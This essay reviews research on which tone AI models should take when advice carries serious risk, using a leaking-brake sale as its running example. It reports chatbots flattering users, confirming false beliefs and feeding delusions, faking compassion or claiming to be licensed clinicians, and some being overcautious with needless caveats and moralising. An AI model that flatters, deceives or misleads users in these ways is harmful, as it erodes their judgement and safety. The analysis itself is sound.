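Many of the regretted actions were messages that Claude had drafted and users had sent to partners, former partners or relatives. These users came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Other users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them expressed no regret. Some users cited Claude's verdicts on other people to justify increasingly aggressive behaviour towards neighbours and family members.

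When users treated Claude as an authority, they most often cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser. The more strongly they deferred to it, the more often risky conversations contained signs that a distortion had occurred. This fits the idea that apparent expertise makes advice more influential. But people who defer strongly may be more vulnerable in other ways, and they may see Claude as an expert because it has been right before, regardless of how it writes.

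Claude's manner in the worst cases was mostly far from professional. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing emphatically, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The next most common way was false precision, where it gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person secretly feels. False precision is closer to a professional register, because an exact figure looks like a measurement. Claude seldom invented facts outright.

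Few of these cases involve calm, professional answers, but that doesn't show such answers are harmless. "SMOKING GUN" is easy to recognise as a warning sign in a transcript. But if a woman gets a wrong answer about her medicines in a calm tone, she may thank the assistant and leave, and the record wouldn't show that she later fell ill.

The records are even less informative about advice to wrong someone else. The screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so a question about how to hide a brake fault from a buyer might not appear in the data. The researchers also found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with the user's own values. But such cases are hard to detect, because someone who has come to think an act is acceptable has no reason to complain about it.

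Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Similarly, the health workers in Rajasthan preferred the voice that misled them most.

### Delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a survey, a support group and journalists. A language model labelled each message, and in a sample its labels matched the researchers' own 78% of the time.

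More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very important. Every user saw messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to have feelings. In 82 messages, users described violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in only about a sixth of these cases.

Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained signs of delusion, so their figures don't measure how common the problem is. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users. Chatbots may flatter most people this much, in which case flattery alone would not explain why these 19 became deluded.

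Even a full chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Blaming a particular tone is even harder, because a flattering chatbot usually also agrees with the user's false beliefs. Confirming those beliefs in a professional register might have been just as harmful.

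### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also allege that it abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Iowa accuses the chatbot of pretending to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Florida had sued in June, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes a passage calling ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion". The states have yet to prove these allegations.

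OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had already built in protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and would add more. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted industry-wide policies.

The states therefore object to a voice that is too friendly, not too clinical. Moore and colleagues mention that 42 attorneys general had similarly written to chatbot developers in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". But a state that sues under a consumer protection law has a reason to emphasise fake friendship, because it is easier to present as deception than a calm answer that happens to be wrong. Florida also alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and such assurances could make people trust its advice in any register.

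Complaints about chatbots' professional authority have involved chatbots that allegedly claimed to be clinicians. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. His office alleged that chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications. Meta replied that it labels its AIs clearly and that they are not licensed professionals, and Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers in its chats. If the allegations are true, users were misinformed about who was advising them, much like the Yale students who read an article under Oppenheimer's name. The invented licence could then have caused any harm that followed, even if the chatbot had talked like a friend.

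## Should an assistant change its register when the stakes are high?

If an assistant discusses a wine stain and a leaking brake line in the same even tone, readers can tell only from the content that the brake line could kill someone. Its developer could have it add a disclaimer, a hedge, a frightening warning or a moral remark, or change its whole register. Researchers have tested several of these additions, but they usually measured whether people trusted the AI less, not whether they took the danger more seriously.

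### General disclaimers

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chatbot's answer about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also read that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be unreliable. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. More than half failed a later check on whether they remembered such a notice, but excluding them did not change the result.

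A warning did help in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 419 Americans each rated 18 answers. A third of the answers were true, a third subtly false and a third blatantly false. One question was what colour the sun looks from space. The true answer was white, the subtly false one pale violet, and the blatantly false one a neon green that space agencies had kept secret. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

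| Answer | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but did not change those of true answers, so it seems to have slightly improved people's discernment and not just made them suspicious. That may also explain the German result, because the answer about sunscreen was correct and a warning that worked the same way would not have changed its rating.

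But the benefit was small. Even with the warning, people rated the subtly false answers above the middle of the scale, and they were about as willing to share what they read as they were without it. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model that Nahar and colleagues had told to invent falsehoods. A current assistant's mistakes are more likely to be subtle, like the pale violet sun, than obvious, like the neon green one.

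A standing notice also appears under every reply, so readers can't learn from it that the answer about brakes needs more care than the one about wine. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, a warning icon made no difference to people who didn't click to verify the answer.

### Warnings about specific risks

More detailed warnings have a larger effect on trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared them with the usual notice in an experiment with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example from a conversation about health. In one example, a chatbot assumed that a user planning a family with a partner had a husband. This group rated how important each risk was and wrote a short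 reflection. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

People who had seen the cards trusted AI less for health information. Their average trust was 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. Explaining why language models make such mistakes had no clear additional effect.

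But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which was not a significant difference. Zhou and colleagues had expected an increase. People evidently learned to trust AI less without feeling better able to decide which questions to ask it. The experiment can't show whether the cards improved discernment, because nobody had to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

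The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a disability or illness, but they had almost no effect on people's preference for a chatbot as an emotional companion. The delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed look more like companionship than medical advice, so a risk message may do least for people whose conversations become delusional.

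In exploratory analyses, people who knew more about AI became more confident after seeing the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust but gained no confidence. They may need help deciding what to do next, such as which questions to ask a pharmacist.

A developer couldn't reasonably show a series of cards before every reply. The cards also covered the weaknesses of AI rather than the danger of any particular act. The man with the failing brakes would have learned from them that chatbots can be biased or wrong, but nothing about what might happen to the buyer.

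### Hedges

A hedge can show doubt about one particular answer. Zhou and colleagues review research suggesting that when AI systems communicate uncertainty, people can trust them more appropriately and rely on them less when they are wrong, though the effects vary between tasks and users. Explicit first-person doubt seems to lower agreement more than words such as "perhaps" do.

Hedges can make dangerous guidance safer or more dangerous, depending on what they qualify. Take two sentences that an assistant might write to a woman asking about her medicines:

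- "These two medicines are probably safe together."
- "Taking these two medicines together might cause bleeding."

The hedge in the first sentence weakens a reassurance and gives her a reason to check. The hedge in the second weakens a warning, and she may decide the risk is too vague to worry about. A rule to hedge more at high stakes would have both effects. Stating the doubt and the danger separately would be more useful, as in "I'm not certain these medicines interact, but if they do, the bleeding could be fatal, so ask a pharmacist before taking both."

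Hedges also lose their value if they appear everywhere. A reader who sees "may" in every paragraph about stains, taxes and medicines cannot tell where the assistant has a real reason for doubt.

### Frightening people

Health campaigns have long used fear, for instance by putting pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), which found that frightening messages were generally effective, and more so when they also told people how to respond to the risk. This fits the Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory of health communication that distinguishes how threatened people feel from how able they feel to do something about it.

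This is good evidence that people don't simply shut out bad news, but weaker evidence for using an alarmed tone. A campaign mainly frightens people by telling them how severe a danger is and how easily it could happen to them, and a writer can do that in calm prose. "The car may not stop, and you could be killed" is frightening without capital letters or an exclamation mark. It also gives more information than "brake maintenance is advisable", so comparing the two would not test the effect of emotion alone.

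Given the finding about how to respond, an assistant that warns a man about his brakes should also tell him to leave the car where it is and call a garage. An alarmed reply without those instructions could be less useful than a dull one with them.

### Moral comment

A moral remark could restore some of the friction that a neutral reply lacks. The usual objection is that people dislike lectures and may respond with what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be restricting their freedom. A seller who reads that he should be ashamed of himself may defend his right to sell his car as he likes and stop thinking about the buyer.

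There is better evidence that moral comment fails than that it backfires. Advice to be honest made no clear difference to cheating in the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues, and direct orders had mixed results in the experiment by Haslam and colleagues. Neither experiment tested a chatbot that scolded participants.

Moral argument seems to have more effect, since the chatbots built by Lyu and colleagues changed people's judgements by discussing principles with them. A remark such as "you should be ashamed" contains no argument to consider. "He'll be driving his children in it" gives the seller a reason, if it is true, and lets him judge for himself.

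### Keeping one calm voice

The first argument for keeping the same neutral register even when the stakes are high is that it respects the person asking. Adults make risky decisions about their own lives all the time, and someone who asks about the risks of fasting or a recreational drug has usually heard disapproval already. A calm answer treats the question as an ordinary request for information.

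A calm tone may also improve the content of an assistant's advice, because users may tell it more. People often leave out relevant facts when they ask chatbots about their health, and shame may make them leave out more. A man who drinks heavily may mention it to an assistant that sounds calm, but not to one that sounded dismayed by his last question. If he doesn't mention it, the assistant may recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for heavy drinkers.

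The last argument for a constant register is predictability. Users don't have to guess what a change in tone means, and developers have only one register to test.

The main objection to an even register is that it removes a signal people are used to getting. When a mechanic who has been chatting about the weather looks under the car and goes quiet, the owner knows something is wrong before hearing what it is. A reader who skims five numbered steps about a stain and then five about brakes gets no such signal. The identical layout may even make the brake problem seem as routine as the stain.

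Words can supply most of what the tone leaves out, provided they are precise and the danger comes in the first sentence.

### Changing the voice with the danger

Supporters of variation can point out that human experts change their register to suit the situation. A doctor who explains a harmless rash in a relaxed way will speak more slowly and seriously when she has found a tumour. The change is honest because it matches the facts, and it conveys the seriousness to people who would not take in a technical description.

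It is less obvious which register the assistant should change to. The people who answer emergency calls usually stay calm, since a frightened caller needs to follow instructions, but they also use short, direct commands. "Put the phone on speaker and press hard on the wound" shows little emotion, but it doesn't sound like a medical report either. In the Rajasthan experiment, health workers rejected nearly all the wrong advice when it was given in the health department's official voice, and Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that chatbots switch between voices according to the situation. An assistant could therefore become more emotional, more direct or more formal as the stakes rise, and evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

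Any such change depends on the assistant's ability to recognise danger. Suppose that it answers 1,000 questions, 20 of which are dangerous. It recognises 18 of the dangerous ones, but it also mistakes 5% of the other 980 for dangerous. It would then use its serious voice 67 times:

18 correct alarms + 49 false alarms = 67

Only 27% of the serious replies would concern a real danger. Users could learn to ignore a serious tone, just as hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from monitors become slower to respond to them (alarm fatigue). If the assistant mistook only 1% of harmless questions for dangerous ones, there would be about 10 false alarms, and 64% of the serious replies would concern a real danger. Small improvements in accuracy matter a great deal because harmless questions are so much more common.

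The two dangers that the assistant missed create a different problem. Both are among the 933 questions answered in the ordinary voice, of which about 0.2% involve danger, compared with 2% of all questions. Users would be right to find the ordinary voice reassuring, but it would also reassure the two people in danger. If the assistant's voice never changed, they could not infer from its calm wording whether they were in danger.

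Such misses are likely because an assistant may know too little about a person to judge the stakes, or may fail to use what it knows, as ChatGPT did in the health conversations.

Some people also object that emotional wording is manipulative. An assistant that writes "I'm really frightened for you" may have no such feeling, and the states suing OpenAI accuse ChatGPT of faking compassion. A developer that learns how to alarm users could also use that skill to keep them subscribing or to influence their politics. Matching the tone to the facts partly answers this objection, since a warning is not manipulative merely because it is upsetting. But users cannot easily check whether the alarm is proportionate to the danger.

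Finally, a stern assistant may lose its users, as the health workers' dislike of the department's chatbot suggests. Those who leave may turn to a careless chatbot or an anonymous forum, where the assistant's warnings won't reach them. None of the studies described here tracked where users went, so the size of this risk is unknown. Developers should therefore measure whether people come back, as well as whether they reject bad advice in a single session.

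### Saying who does what to whom

An assistant could also keep the same emotional tone and always state the act, who would do it and who it could hurt. "If you don't tell the buyer, he could crash" contains no alarm or condemnation, but the seller can see his own part in what might happen.

The same rule applies to every question, so the assistant doesn't have to judge the stakes before choosing a register. It also doesn't need to pretend to have feelings, and it can keep technical terms as long as they are precise.

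However, the evidence is mixed on whether naming the agent and the victim changes people's judgements. The better argument for plain language is that users need this information to make a decision, whether or not it changes their minds.

The main difficulty with more direct language is that people may hear an accusation. "You would be deceiving a man who trusts you" names the act, the agent and the victim, but it also passes judgement. Condemning words can change people's reactions, as "torture" did in the experiments by Rios and Mischkowski. A workable rule would be to describe what the person would do and what could follow from it, without using words that pass judgement. For example, an assistant could say, "You know about the leak and he doesn't."

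A rule that an assistant should say plainly who caused a harm or who might suffer it needs an exception for facts that do not help the person decide what to do. A woman who has just taken too many tablets by mistake needs to know whom to call, and telling her who caused the problem could be unkind and would only delay her. If someone asks how to fix a squeaking door, it would be absurd to name a possible victim.

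### What the developers' rules require

Large developers publish some of their rules, and these have recently moved away from detailed instructions about style. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company chose this structure because its models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company dropped most of the rules on style.

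The new Spec still affects tone. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant could therefore vary its register with the situation, since professionals don't give bad news the way they give directions. But this norm is much less specific than the 2025 fentanyl example, which showed developers and users exactly which sentence OpenAI considered too moralising.

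Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that describes moral friction without using the term. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. The example is well chosen, since many of the regretted actions in Anthropic's records were messages that Claude had drafted. It also suggests that OpenAI sees friction mainly as something for the model to state, without needing to change its register.

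Mowshowitz objects that, along with its style rules, OpenAI removed earlier instructions for the model to be kind, to be curious and to love humanity, which he argues are not matters of style. This matters here because a developer that treats concern for people as a matter of style may think it can safely leave that concern out.

Other parts of OpenAI's rules limit how far tone can vary. One of its highest principles, which the October update left unchanged, is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said that customisation should never override any rule above the weakest level, the "guidelines". Users can change guidelines implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate thereby allows swearing. An assistant playing a pirate should therefore be able to give the brake warning in a pirate's voice,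 but should not leave it out. In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the familiar failures of overcautious assistants. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, and it may appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant. When someone's life is at risk, it should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information, regardless of what the business deploying it has asked for. Under these rules, Claude may sound more serious when the danger is real, but it may not use alarm merely to influence people.

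Anthropic is also wary of fixed rules about sensitive subjects. Its example, as described by the news site The Decoder, is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Anthropic worries that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is an argument against the common response to high stakes of attaching the same referral to everything. But a fixed rule is easier to check than good judgement, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT often failed to refer people when it should have. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic describes balancing honesty and compassion as one of the difficult trade-offs on which it advises Claude.

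Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies mostly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. In practice, the difference in tone may be smaller than this suggests, since both companies oppose lecturing users and want them to know about serious danger.

Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is mainly about keeping people in control of very powerful AI. That is a different problem from which register an assistant should use. Microsoft also intends the code to guide the development of models from 2027, so it doesn't show how the company's current assistants talk to a user in danger.

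All these documents describe how assistants are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic has said something similar about Claude. Finding out how an assistant actually sounds when the stakes are high therefore requires testing it.

### The brakes at three levels of danger

Suppose the man selling his car asks what to tell the buyer, and the assistant gives sound advice. In the mildest case, the brakes squeak but work normally. In the middle case, the pads are worn, so the car takes longer to stop. In the most serious case, the brakes are leaking fluid and could fail altogether. The table shows how an assistant might reply under each approach.

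| Fault | Constant professional register | Register that varies with the stakes | Plain at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeak | "Disclosure of the brake noise is advisable. Braking performance is unaffected." | "Might as well mention the squeak. It's harmless." | "Tell the buyer the brakes squeak. They still stop the car normally." |
| Worn pads | "Disclosure of the worn brake pads is advisable. Stopping distance is increased, with a risk of collision." | "You need to tell the buyer about the pads. The car takes longer to stop, and that could cause a crash." | "Tell the buyer the pads are worn. The car takes longer to stop, so he could hit someone." |
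| Leaking fluid | "The vehicle should not be driven before repair. Disclosure of the leak is essential, as brake failure could be fatal." | "Stop. Nobody should drive this car until you've fixed the leak. Please tell the buyer. The brakes could fail and kill someone." | "Don't let anyone drive the car until you've fixed the leak, and tell the buyer about it. If the brakes fail, he could die or kill someone else." |

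Register hardly matters for the squeak. The professional reply is a little pompous and might make the seller think the noise is more serious than it is, but no one will be hurt.

The worn brake pads are a harder case because the right level of concern is uncertain. An assistant that varies its register has to decide whether a longer stopping distance is serious without knowing whether the pads will last six months or have worn down to the metal. If it chooses the relaxed voice, its tone may undo the effect of its words. The other two approaches avoid this decision, and the plain reply also makes clear that someone other than the buyer could get hurt.

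People most want the voice to change in the case of the leak. The reply that changes register is the hardest to overlook, and "Stop" is useful if the seller is about to hand over the keys. But all three replies tell the seller not to let anyone drive the car and warn that somebody could die. If he reads them carefully, they should differ much less from one another than from "the braking system requires attention". The case for a more urgent voice is therefore strongest when people skim, panic or have only seconds to act.

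An assistant could also combine these approaches. It could keep the same emotional tone however high the stakes, name the people involved, and change only the order and length of its sentences when the danger is immediate, so that the instruction to stop driving comes first. The reply would have the directness of an emergency call without the alarm. No experiment described here has tested this combination, and it would still fail if the assistant mistook a dangerous leak for a harmless one.

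### Advice that no tone can repair

Each reply in that table recommends telling the buyer. If the assistant advises silence, changing the tone does not make the buyer safer. "This is a terrible thing to do, but don't mention the leak" contains the same bad advice as "Disclosure is not recommended", and the seller can follow it just as easily.

A warning does even less to stop somebody who already intends harm, because he can use the information and ignore the warning. Moral comment is worth considering for a person who is undecided or hasn't thought about the consequences, but an assistant often can't tell such a person from one who has made up his mind. When the information would make serious harm much easier, the assistant should decide whether to provide it at all before choosing a tone.

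False advice needs correction for a similar reason. When ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed baby, a more worried tone would not have made the advice right. It might have done more harm, because urgency can rush people into acting on a mistake. Hedging would have helped only if it had led the parent to ask a doctor.

Respect for an adult's freedom to risk his own life also gives the assistant no reason to help the seller hide a risk from somebody else. If a man understands the danger and chooses to drive his own leaking car down a private track, an assistant can reasonably warn him and leave the choice to him. The buyer has made no such choice, because he doesn't know about the leak.

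An assistant that refuses to help a seller hide a car's leak still has to choose a register. "I can't in good conscience assist with deception" could start an argument about the seller's character. "I won't help you hide the leak, because the buyer could be killed" is just as firm and gives the reason. The assistant can still help the seller sell the car honestly, for example by working out a price that allows for the repair.
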